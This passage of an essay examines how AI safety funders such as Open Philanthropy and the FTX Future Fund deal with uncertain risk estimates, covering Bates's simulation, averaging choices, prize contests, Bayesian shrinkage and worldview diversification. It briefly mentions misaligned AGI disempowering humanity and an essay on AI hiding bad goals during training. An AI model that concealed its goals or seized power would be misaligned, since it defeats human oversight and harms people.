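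Something similar may have happened at Open Philanthropy. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a researcher with some inside knowledge said that the foundation's central estimates had made little difference to its grants for technical research. The researcher said that people almost always prefer to prepare for early or very dangerous AI because they can influence those scenarios more easily. A funder comparing two projects that target the same scenario doesn't need to know how likely it is.

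The choice between AI safety and global health is much less sensitive. If malaria nets save a life for $5,000, the grant is still more than 50 times as cost-effective as nets after any one of the three changes. After all three, it is only about 15% more cost-effective, and one more adjustment, such as allowing for projects that backfire, would reverse the result. That adjustment cut the expected benefit by 43% in the Rethink Priorities example, and the same cut here would raise the grant's cost to about $7,600 per life.

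A table like this can also make a decision look safer than it is, because the analyst chooses how far to move each input. Nothing in the example rules out an effect a hundred times smaller than the first guess. Jason Schukraft, who worked on setting priorities among catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, told job applicants that the result of a back-of-the-envelope calculation there "depends heavily on the worldview assumptions you plug in". He said the foundation had no agreed view on timelines or the probability of catastrophe, though his team might survey senior staff to see how far their answers differed.

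### Simulating with ranges instead of single numbers

Changing inputs by hand shows how the result would change if they were wrong, but not how likely they are to be wrong. A simulation, like Sempere's or Rethink Priorities', accounts for this likelihood by drawing each input at random from a distribution and recalculating the result thousands of times.

The grant example is small enough to work through without a computer. Suppose that the original and pessimistic values of each input are equally likely, and that they vary independently. There are then eight equally likely combinations, with prices running from $7 million to $3.5 billion per basis point. A funder could summarise them in several ways:

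| Summary | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Cost divided by the average risk reduction | $38 million |
| Midpoint of the two middle prices | $208 million |
| Average of the eight prices | $630 million |

The first figure is the one to use for expected value, because it comes from averaging the benefit. The combination with all three original values has a one in eight chance of being right but accounts for 69% of the average benefit. The average price gives the most weight to the worst combination, in which the grant achieves almost nothing.

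Sempere's estimate for technical research is a far more extreme case, with a mean of $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times its median. The simulation's results varied so widely, with a standard deviation of about $70 trillion, that a handful of runs determines the mean, and running the simulation again could give a very different one.

The cause is probably that Sempere used a beta distribution, as he often does for quantities between 0 and 1, for the risk removed by the AI safety community. His range was 0.01% to 2%, and a beta distribution with 90% of its probability in that range also gives a lot of probability to values very close to zero. Dividing a cost by such values produces enormous prices, and the true average price is infinite. The average risk reduction per dollar, by contrast, is only 3.6 times its median in Sempere's results.

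Even his more stable thresholds depend somewhat on whether they use the median or the mean. For the "mega Manhattan project", the median price was $3.2 billion per basis point and the mean was $6.6 billion, so whether a project at $5 billion per basis point passes the test depends on which is used.

Simulations also show that errors in different inputs partly cancel. Suppose a funder multiplies three inputs and is 90% sure that each is within a factor of ten of the best guess. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the funder can be 90% sure that the answer is within a factor of 54, not a thousand. Sempere therefore thinks estimators often don't need to worry much about narrowing each range. The cancellation disappears if the errors are linked, for example because someone who overrates the danger also overrates the work meant to reduce it.

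### "Dissolving" AI risk

The best-known simulation of AI risk itself is in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Alex Bates wrote for a prize contest that the FTX Future Fund announced in 2022. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises. They assumed that someone invents AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

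| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets an opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
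| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. For each step, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplies the six answers, so one run might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether people could contain a hostile AI. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

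The typical result is low because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. In Bates's illustration, six steps at 60% each give a total of about 5%. If one of the first five steps is 10% instead, the product of those five is about 1%, and the total can be no higher even if the sixth step is certain.

A smaller example shows what happens to the average. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%:

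> both high: 90% × 90% = 81%
>
> one high and one low: 90% × 10% = 9% (this can happen in two ways)
>
> both low: 10% × 10% = 1%

Three of the four results are below 10%, and the median is 9%. But the average is 25%, the same result as using the 50% average for each step. Including the uncertainty therefore lowers the median without changing the average.

When Bates varied Carlsmith's original numbers by no more than 1%, the result almost matched Carlsmith's multiplication, so the skew comes from large disagreements about the steps. Shortening the chain to four steps produced fewer extremely low results but barely changed the headline figure. About half of the results in the main analysis were below 3%. That share fell to about 35% to 40% when the simulation used only the experts' answers, or an adjusted version of the estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers.

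### Which average to bet on

Many readers accepted the simulation but rejected the 1.6%. Open Philanthropy later gave Bates a prize in its own contest. In the comments on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been the ordinary average of the runs, 9.7%. A funder's expected benefit is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 19% should count the same as a risk of 10%.

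Bates's headline estimate is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, the analyst converts each of n probabilities into odds (20% becomes 1 to 4), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For probabilities of 20% and 0.2%, this gives about 2%, compared with an ordinary average of about 10%. For 99% and 60%, it gives 92%, compared with just under 80%.

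This explains the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. Bates also used geometric means of odds to summarise the answers for each step. This method raised the figures for steps that most people thought likely, and then lowered the figure for the small final products. With ordinary averages at both stages, both results would be about 9.7%, apart from random noise, because the draws for different steps are independent.

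Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI defended the geometric mean in the same discussion. He said it had the best record for combining people's forecasts of complex events, and that an ordinary average gives too much influence to one person with a very high estimate. The choice makes a large difference for the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, whose answers have an ordinary average of about 17% and a geometric mean of odds of about 1.3%. Leaving out the two lowest answers raises the ordinary average only to 20%, but raises the geometric mean to 7%.

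The record Sevilla cited covers real people's forecasts, whereas most of Bates's 5,000 results combine answers in a way that no respondent did. A funder should use the average of these results if they represent ways the world might be, but if they represent people's opinions, it makes more sense to calculate each person's own total first.

Sevilla's main objection to the essay was that drawing each answer separately ignores any correlation between a person's answers. Someone who gives a high probability for one step may tend to give high probabilities for others. In the two-step example, if each person gives either two high answers or two low ones, the only possible results are 81% and 1%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. When asked directly, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%, which is another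 reason to doubt that the simulation captured what they believed, although Bates would reply that intuition misleads people about long chains of probabilities.

Assuming AGI is developed, the grant in the worked example costs about $7 million per basis point of risk reduced if the average risk estimate is 9.7%, and $43 million if it is 1.6%. Technical research costs $27 million per basis point, so the grant is more cost-effective than research only with the higher average. It is more cost-effective than malaria nets with either average, since even $43 million per basis point works out to $54 per life. Bates agreed that most worthwhile efforts to reduce AI risk would remain worthwhile at 1.6%.

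### When the spread of results matters

Bates cared more about the spread than the headline figure, and recommended that funders work much harder to find out whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one. People might accept large economic losses to prevent a disaster if the risk is high, but if it is low, they might treat AI much like natural pandemics and prepare mainly to respond.

A simple example shows how valuable this information could be. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and that a drastic restriction on AI would eliminate it but do as much harm as a 12% risk. At the average risk of 10%, the restriction would do more harm than good. Someone who could find out the true risk would impose it only in the 19% case, for a net benefit equal to removing seven percentage points of risk half the time, or 3.5 on average. A funder looking only at the average would miss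 the benefit of finding out.

In the survey, experts and other respondents gave similar answers to most questions, but differed on whether a misaligned AGI would disempower humanity. The experts put the probability at 76% on average, while the others thought it about as likely as not. The answer to that question also strongly affected whether the simulation produced a low or high risk estimate. Bates thought funders would learn more from research on this question than from another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

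The spread also matters if it reflects how much people can change the outcome. One reader of the essay gave the example of a risk that is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The average is 50%, but extra safety work might achieve little in either case, because the problem is either nearly solved or nearly hopeless. The funding formula hides this if the funder estimates the risk separately from the share of it that the work would remove.

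Sampling does not test the model's structure. Bates searched two forums for models that assigned probabilities to the steps leading to catastrophe and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that kept its structure. Every run therefore assumed that catastrophe requires all the steps to go wrong, and considered only a single AGI. In Soares's alternative model, survival requires several things to go right, and his illustrative numbers imply a 77.5% risk. A funder who gave that figure 10% of the weight and Carlsmith's original 5% estimate the other 90% would put the risk at about 12%.

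Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related criticism of a different model, in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection fail. He argues that, because of how the layers relate to each other, someone with no reason to favour one answer over another should end up with a higher probability of doom than the model first seems to imply. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that analysts do not have to ask experts for probabilities, and recommends other ways to express uncertainty when there is so little evidence.

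### The Future Fund's offer

A funder can also pay outsiders to challenge its inputs. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed or informed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, wrote that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should be focusing on AI even more.

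| Claim | Fund's position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund defined AGI as AI that would change the world as much as programs able to do any person's job for $25 an hour or less. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of the fund's probabilities to a threshold, and $1.5 million for moving either of the first two below 3% or above 75%.

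The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position. It guaranteed $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to at least three more. The threshold prizes rewarded only disagreement, so the reference prize gave people who agreed with the fund a reason to enter.

Beckstead described his probabilities as fair betting odds rather than the output of a detailed and well-tested model. He relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's research, including Carlsmith's report, Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors. Two of the largest funders of AI safety were therefore using much of the same evidence, so a mistake in it could have affected both.

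If the 15% also applies to AGI that arrives after 2070, the fund's position implies a 9% risk of catastrophe by 2100. The risk would be 2.1% at both lower thresholds and 21% at the upper threshold for catastrophe. The example grant would cost about $8 million per basis point at the fund's 9%, $33 million at 2.1% and $3 million at 21%. Even $33 million works out to about $41 per life saved, so on these figures the thresholds would affect choices between existential risks or between AI projects, but not the choice between AI and global health.

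Beckstead acknowledged that entrants had reason to be suspicious, since people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety might not want to admit that it was a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters to independently review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied someone a large prize, that person would receive at least $200,000, with at most one such award for each of the three questions. The panel could also recommend additional smaller prizes.

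Bates's chance of winning a threshold prize depended heavily on which average was used. An estimate of 1.6% was below the 3% threshold for the $1.5 million prize, while 9.7% was too high even for the 7% threshold. Beckstead had a bet in mind, and fair betting odds call for the ordinary average, 9.7%, so the essay had little chance of winning. Nobody collected a threshold prize. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, six weeks before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying the prizes would very probably never be paid.

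### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy started a smaller replacement in March 2023. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. Schukraft and Favaloro hoped to draw out work that people had begun for the Future Fund. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed the judges' beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

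The judges were anonymous employees from the global health and longtermist sides of the foundation. Their initial estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The first range runs from the Future Fund's lower prize threshold to its upper one, and the second extends beyond both thresholds. The judges' estimates therefore differed by more than the Future Fund's own estimates would have had to move for it to pay $500,000.

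Thorstad asked for a broader panel. He wrote that a foundation would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the other places with outside experts, and that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their own views when they judge them. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but wanted the essays to change its own thinking, which outsiders would find harder to represent. The Future Fund had done both by making the main decision itself and paying outsiders to check it. Open Philanthropy did use a different outside check, the 2023 adversarial collaboration between people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical.

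The contest drew 135 entries. The table also includes a separate Open Philanthropy award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the persuasion tournament.

| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead |
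| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI that hides bad goals during training is less than 1% likely by default |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past cases can provide a starting probability for AI catastrophe |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Uncertainty about each step makes low-risk worlds likely |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $75,000 | Tournament forecasts, separate from the contest |

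Some readers complained that the prize money had gone to arguments for lower risk or later arrival. One was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be playing down the danger just as it was becoming urgent. The list of winners largely fits the complaint, since four of the six essays argue directly for lower risk, and Halperin and his co-authors argue that either AI is far off or investors have badly mispriced it. The title of Freitas-Groff's essay doesn't show which way it argues, but Schukraft said the winners as a group were more sceptical about AI risk than the foundation's staff. The tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe were also lower than most of the judges' estimates.

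This did not surprise Schukraft, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the foundation's views. That explains why the winners disagreed with the staff, but not why they all disagreed in the same direction. A judge who put the risk at 5% or 20% could have learned just as much from a good argument for 60%. At least one losing entry disagreed in the other direction on timelines. In it, Marius Hobbhahn argued that correcting the biological anchors model would make its forecast for AGI earlier.

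The list of winners alone can't show whether the judges were biased. The chance of all six winners arguing for lower risk or later arrival would have been under 2% if half of the good entries had done so, but 26% if 80% had. Critics of a funder's views may well be more likely to enter a contest that asks for challenges, and sceptics were the obvious critics of a foundation known for worrying about AI. A fair test would compare the winners with the finalists.

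Most forecasters have since moved their timelines earlier, which favours Hobbhahn's side. The essay on markets was also the most disputed winner. Its argument is that people who expected either an AI boom or an AI disaster would save less and borrow more, which would push up long-term interest rates. Several commenters thought investors had not considered either outcome. Matthew Barnett doubted that rates would rise even if investors had considered them, because excitement about AI could make people more eager to invest. Ted Sanders replied that investors lose money when they are wrong, so their indifference was still some evidence.

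The contest seems to have had a modest effect on its organizers' views. When a reader asked how much the foundation's views had changed, Schukraft said the essays had not moved the judges "a ton". He gave no probabilities from before and after the contest, although another reader asked which entries had changed anyone's mind. He also stressed that the judges did not endorse every winning argument, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

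A moderate change in the risk estimate would not have altered many decisions. If a judge lowered their estimate of the risk, conditional on AGI, from 20% to 15%, the cost of the grant in the worked example would rise from $3.5 million to $4.6 million per basis point. The grant would miss a fixed bar of $27 million per basis point only if the judge's estimate fell below about 2.6%, roughly half the lowest estimate on the panel.

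## Decision rules for estimates that cannot be trusted

Sensitivity analysis can show that an estimate is unreliable, but the funder still has to decide what to do with the money. The funder can correct the estimate for its unreliability and then choose the option with the highest expected value. A funder can also limit the weight given to any single argument, split the budget so that no single estimate determines the whole allocation, or use a rule that does not need exact probabilities. Splitting the budget is the stated policy of the largest AI safety funder. The other methods are mostly proposals, or habits of judgment that outsiders cannot check.

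### Shrinking the estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued for correcting estimates. He was responding to donors who multiplied several rough guesses and took the product at face value because they thought it was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought they were ignoring what they already knew, that very few charities achieve extraordinary results. An extraordinary estimate is therefore probably partly due to error. In the comments, Toby Ord compared this to IQ tests, where the average score is 100, so someone who scores 150 on one test should expect a lower score on the next.

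The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each with the average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scored about 3.8, and a beer with a hundred of them scored about 4.9.

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei, now of Anthropic, worked out for him. It combines the estimate with a prior, which is what the donor believed before seeing the estimate. Both the prior and the estimate's error follow bell curves, and each figure counts in proportion to its precision:

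> adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In Karnofsky's example, the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a project is worth 10.

| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
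| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Independent estimates that agree deserve more trust. Ten separate estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, would raise the adjusted figure from 0.1 to 0.9. The figure would rise much less if all ten relied on the same report. Published estimates of AI risk often share sources; the Future Fund, for example, relied on Open Philanthropy's research.

Karnofsky did not want donors to run this formula on real charities, because nobody knows the right prior. A reader, David Barry, calculated how much the choice of prior matters. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed it described one of the best 5% of charities in the field. A typical charity in the field would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about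 $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

Karnofsky preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. He also objected to rough discounts, such as cutting every speculative estimate by 90%, because the right discount depends on how weak the estimate is and how far it is from the prior. In the comments, Amodei's summary was that Karnofsky accepted expected value as a goal but distrusted explicit calculations as a way to reach it.

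### Pascal's mugging and the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky also used the formula to answer a puzzle that Yudkowsky had named Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless he gets it. However unlikely the threat is, he can always name enough victims to make paying look worthwhile.

A donor who gives the threat a 0.01% chance of being real will value paying at 0.0001 × *X*, where *X* is the claimed benefit, and that value grows without limit as *X* grows. Karnofsky assumed instead that a claim of size *X* has an error of about the same size, so the formula gives *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so larger claims count for less unless better evidence supports them.

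In 2012 Karnofsky applied this reasoning to the Singularity Institute, where Salamon had made her estimate of eight lives saved per dollar. Supporters often told him that the institute's goal was important enough to justify donations even if the chance of success was tiny. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the institute's most prominent people also rejected the argument.

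Most of Karnofsky's critique did not depend on the formula. The institute wanted to develop a theory for building "Friendly" AI, whose goals would match what people want. Karnofsky thought that launching an all-powerful AI built on such a theory had a more than 90% chance of going badly, even if 100 of the world's most capable experts had checked the theory. He considered it safer to build tools that recommend actions, as a route planner does, than agents that carry them out. He expected the institute's work to raise the risk of extinction, if it affected that risk at all. He also mentioned the institute's lack of impressive endorsements and the theft of almost $119,000 from it in 2009, when its budget was $541,000.

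Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

A donor could accept all these objections and still maximise expected value, because the objections mainly concern how likely a grant is to work and whether its effect is good or bad. Karnofsky himself thought existential risk was a promising cause and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for other organisations.

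The charge of Pascal's mugging also fits some arguments for AI safety much better than others. Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with people who worry about AI, denied that the case for working on AI risk depends on tiny probabilities. A single grant may have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, but many small contributions to large efforts, such as donations to a political campaign, are also very unlikely to change the outcome. An argument is a Pascal's mugging when the whole effort has almost no chance of making a difference and only the size of the stakes supports it.

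### How the prior decides the result

Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) was the fullest reply to Karnofsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, paid for it.

Kaas began with an example that supports Karnofsky. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 50% chance of being worth 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and are otherwise worthless. An analyst gets the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analyst reports 100, the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54, because such a high value was so unlikely beforehand. But if the chance of a value of 100 had started at 1 in 100, the same report would raise the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4.

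Kaas objected that Karnofsky's bell curve assigns far more extreme odds than either version. It makes a value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0, so hardly any evidence could persuade a donor who believed it. Such a prior would also have ruled out things that have already happened. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones.

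Karnofsky agreed that the bell curve was a simplification. He thought the crucial question was whether the chance of achieving at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. The table compares one claim with another 100 times larger, under three priors less extreme than a bell curve.

| Chance of achieving at least *X* is proportional to | How much rarer the larger claim is | Its chance × size, relative to the smaller claim |
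|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ *X*^1.5 | 1,000 times | one tenth |
| 1 ÷ *X* | 100 times | the same |
| 1 ÷ √*X* | 10 times | ten times |

Under the steepest of these priors, Kaas calculated that one charity in 1,000 would save lives for $1,000 or less, and one in a million for $10 or less. A charity claiming the $10 figure would then need evidence roughly ten times as strong as one claiming $1,000, which is demanding but possible. He added that a donor could quickly rule out most of the million charities because they would be obviously poor candidates. Under the flattest prior, a donor would favor the larger claim before looking at any evidence, and so would pay the mugger. One way to prevent this is to cap the value of any outcome.

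Kaas also suggested assuming that the project either works as claimed or achieves nothing. The $1 million grant in the worked example is estimated to save a life for about $9, while malaria nets cost about $5,000 per life saved. The nets are then the better choice only if the estimate has less than about a 1 in 550 chance of being right.

Shrinkage can be much harsher. Suppose a typical AI safety project really saves a life for $50,000, and the estimate of $9 has a standard error of a factor of about 30. Both are invented figures. Applying Karnofsky's formula on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, gives these results:

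| Standard deviation of real projects | Median cost per life | Cost ÷ expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | $3,500 | $560 |
| A factor of about 3 | $21,000 | $12,000 |

Kaas explained that a funder who maximises expected value should use the last column. The grant does about nine times as much good as nets if projects vary by a factor of ten and less than half as much if they vary by a factor of three, but nobody has measured how much AI safety projects vary.

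A researcher who lowers an estimate because it looks too good has already applied a prior, so a funder who shrinks it again may count the same doubt twice.

Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the essay's title. He had wanted to rule out charities that relied on the size of the stakes without a strong case that they would make a difference. He also thought that comparing charities by their stakes exaggerates the gap between them, because helping one person can lead to others being helped, which also has a small chance of an enormous effect. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how strong a charity's case must be. The main AI safety funders have not published any grant estimates adjusted with Karnofsky's formula.

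### The optimizer's curse

A funder who compares many estimates faces a further bias, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten grants are equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest one has the largest upward error, so the best-looking grant will typically seem about 35 times as good as it is. With a hundred grants, it will typically seem about 320 times as good.

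Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a funder who compares several groups informally and chooses the one that feels best faces much the same optimizer's curse as one who uses a spreadsheet. Muehlhauser had earlier written about how to beat the curse, and Karnofsky's adjustment addresses it without using the name.

Shrinking the estimates toward a prior often doesn't change which grants a funder chooses. If ten grants share the same prior and their estimates are equally uncertain, they all shrink in the same proportion and their ranking doesn't change. The correction matters more when a funder compares a grant with a fixed bar, or a speculative grant with a well-measured one. For example, a funder who screens a hundred applications and approves every estimate below $27 million per basis point will approve some projects only because their estimates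 were too low.

To correct for this, the funder has to know how large the errors usually are. Global health staff can learn that by revisiting old calculations, as Open Philanthropy did with its tuberculosis grant. AI safety funders have no true values to compare with their estimates, so they have to guess the size of the correction too.

### Limiting the weight of one argument

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky recommended a different approach, which he called cluster thinking. Sequence thinking, as he described it, means putting every consideration into one model and accepting the answer. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, working out which option each one favours, and giving the most weight to the perspectives that seem least likely to change with further study.

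His example compares Charity A, which vaccinates children, with Charity B, which does research that might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker cuts B's estimated value by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% because of doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but B still wins because the stakes are so large. A cluster thinker treats B's high estimate as weak evidence in its favour and chooses A because the more reliable considerations support it.

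Suppose a funder gives 30% of the weight to a calculation that favours an AI grant, 40% to the better track record of malaria nets, and 30% to expert opinion, which is evenly divided. Nets win by 55 to 45, whether the calculation makes the AI grant look ten times better or a million times better. Stronger evidence for the calculation would help the AI grant, because it would justify giving the calculation more weight.

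Karnofsky's main reason for the cap was that one missing step can make a long chain of reasoning go badly wrong. He also compared the cap to the way good forecasters combine several models and distrust one that disagrees wildly with the rest. A firm limit on unusual arguments is safer than a discount, because the same poor judgment that makes an argument seem convincing can also distort the discount. For example, a drunk person who has just thought of an excellent reason to jump from a height should not rely on a discount worked out while drunk.

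Karnofsky admitted that cluster thinking can look strange, since it might give equal weight to the claim that Charity A is better run and the claim that Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important. It is also frustrating for critics, who may be told that nothing is wrong with their argument but it won't affect the decision. He advised them to make the argument more reliable or find unrelated arguments for the same conclusion. He preferred sequence thinking for exploring a question and finding new ideas, because it sets out assumptions that other people can check.

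Karnofsky at first took the case for worrying about global catastrophes to be a naive chain of logic, but he gave it more weight after learning how much research lay behind it. His *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) lists the potential risk from advanced AI first.

The result can depend on how the funder divides up the perspectives. Expert opinion and track record may both favour nets because the benefits of nets are easy to measure. A funder who treats them as separate perspectives then counts the same reason twice, much as splitting an argument into more stages can lower its final probability. Open Philanthropy treats a calculation as one consideration among several, which fits cluster thinking. But neither it nor any other major AI safety funder publishes its perspectives and their weights, so outsiders can't distinguish this method from ordinary judgment.

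### Splitting the budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy applied a related idea, worldview diversification, to its whole budget. It defines a worldview as a set of debatable values and assumptions that favours a certain kind of giving. Diversification means putting substantial money behind several worldviews instead of only the one with the highest expected value.

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) illustrates the problem by comparing malaria nets with campaigns against cages for hens. The nets saved a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns improved hens' lives by the equivalent of one hen-year for each cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens do not matter. A funder who relied on a single ranking would probably give all the money to either the nets or the campaigns.

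He gave an argument for splitting that relies only on expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and that ten times as much money achieves only twice as much good:

> everything to the best worldview: 5 × 2 = 10
>
> an equal share for each: 5 + 9 = 14

On the same assumptions, putting everything into the best worldview is the better choice once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar value. The AI grant in the worked example is more than 500 times as cost-effective as nets, even if only people alive today count. A funder who believed that figure could not use this argument to justify giving nets an equal share.

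The assumption about returns can also go out of date. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk, and that returns would fall sharply beyond that. Coefficient Giving now expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

In his other argument, people with different values don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will put some of it into the others' causes. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share the winnings. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the winner gives up half the good they could have done for their own cause, while everyone else gains a great deal.

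*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current explanation, relies most on the claim that some values have no common unit. The same beliefs can then support opposite decisions, depending on the unit used. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hen's year is worth 1% of a human year and a 50% chance that it is worth nothing. Measured in human years, a hen's year is worth 0.5% of a human year on average, which is enough to make the cage campaigns the better choice by a wide margin. Measured in hen-years, a human year is worth either 100 or infinitely many, so the average is infinite and nets are the better choice.

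In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own funding bar. It expected to recommend putting at least 50% into buckets focused on the long-term future, including AI safety, and about 10% into straightforward charity such as GiveWell's recommendations. Staff would supply estimates and arguments, but Good Ventures' funders would make the final decision.

A bucket also lets a funder take an exceptional opportunity that a single ranking would reject. In one of Open Philanthropy's examples, cage campaigns do the equivalent of five human years of good per dollar, while ordinary health charities do 1/500 of a year. A rare medical opportunity that does two years per dollar would be 1,000 times as good as the usual health grants but would still rank below the campaigns, so it would be funded only if some money were reserved for human health.

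One objection is that the split is arbitrary. Good Ventures listed three buckets, but Coefficient Giving now has four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. If each got an equal share, moving from three to four would cut the share for catastrophic risk from a third to a quarter without any new information about AI. Coefficient Giving does not promise equal shares and says it generally considers how credible each worldview is, with no "precise formula" for the balance. Someone still has to judge that credibility and decide which views differ enough to count separately.

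Splitting a budget into fixed buckets limits the damage from a bad estimate. If a funder wrongly raises the value it places on future lives a thousandfold, a single ranking could shift the whole budget, while a fixed bucket would limit the effect to that bucket's share. But the split does not help a grant officer choose between two AI safety projects in the same bucket.

### When even the direction is unclear

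Every method so far assumes that a funder can judge whether a grant is more likely to help or to harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has examined cases in which this may be impossible, a problem known as cluelessness. An action's unintended effects can continue for centuries and may matter more than the intended ones.

Some of this ignorance is harmless. Helping a stranger across the road could change whom they meet and eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it could just as easily prevent one. We have no reason to think either outcome is more likely, so the two cancel out. *Pascal's Mugging and abandoning credences* applies similar reasoning to the mugger, who could be equally likely to do what he says or the exact opposite.

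Greaves's harder cases are those with specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. AI safety research is one example, because it might also speed up AI development. Regulation that might push development abroad is another. The good and bad effects have different causes and sizes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. A funder could study them for years and still not know which is larger.

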